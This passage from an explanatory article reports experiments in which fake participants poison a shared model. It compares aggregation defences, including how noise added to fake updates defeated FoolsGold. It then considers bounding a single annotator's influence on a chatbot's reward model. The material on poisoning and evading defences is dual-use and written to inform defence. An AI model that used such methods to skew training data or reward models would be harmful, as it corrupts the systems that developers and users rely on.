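| Median of each parameter | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| Average without the extreme values | 0.88 | 0.19 |
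| Krum (keeps the update closest to its neighbours) | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| FoolsGold (reduces the weight of similar participants) | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Identity check, then weighted average | 0.87 | 0.87 |

With 33% fakes, the median and the other two majority-based rules worked almost as well as if there had been no attack, but with 50% they did worse than plain averaging. The study didn't test shares in between, so it doesn't show exactly the share at which the rules start to fail. They also failed at 50% when all the fakes sent the same random update, although Krum still worked when each fake sent a different one.

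FoolsGold withstood the attack because the fakes' updates resembled each other more than the honest hospitals' updates did. When Tertulino and colleagues added random noise to each fake's update, the honest hospitals' updates were more alike than the fakes', and FoolsGold gradually gave all the weight to the fakes. Its score fell to 0.46 with only five fakes. With annotators, this kind of rule could also penalise honest people who happen to agree.

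The identity check accepted updates only from hospitals that a trusted authority had approved, so the number of fake participants made no difference. The check didn't help against approved hospitals that cheated. When the two largest reversed their data, the score fell to 0.41 with a weighted average but stayed at 0.89 with a median. The identity check kept dishonest participants in the minority, and the median limited that minority's influence.

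The model had only 4,225 parameters, and hospitals are easier to verify than visitors to a public website. The hospitals were also predicting a fact, so the tests were not subject to the limits that honest disagreement places on any aggregation rule.

### Use in a full-scale reward model

No one appears to have published an experiment in which a full-scale reward model was trained with one of these rules and tested against prolific or coordinated annotators. The work on limiting each person's influence consists mainly of proofs and simulations, and people on Community Notes rate short texts that all serve the same purpose.

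A developer could keep most of a reward model fixed and fit only its last layer, or a few low-rank weights, for each person. They would then score every answer with each person's model and combine the scores with a regularised median. This takes more computation than using a single reward model, especially during reinforcement learning, which needs scores for very many answers. To save time, the developer could train one reward model to imitate the combined scores, but this would no longer exactly guarantee the bound on each person's influence.

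Lipschitz resilience covers only the step that combines people's scores, so the developer would also need to protect the shared part of the model. If the lower layers were trained on pooled comparisons, a prolific annotator will have influenced how the model represents answers before the individual fitting begins.

A small limit on scores can still allow a large change in the chatbot. With L = 0.1, one person can change the gap between two answers by up to 0.2. Under a weak KL penalty (k = 10), a change of 0.2 multiplies the odds of producing one answer instead of the other by exp(2), or about 7.4. A chatbot that would have produced each answer half the time could then produce one of them 88% of the time. The developer would therefore have to choose L and the strength of the KL penalty together.
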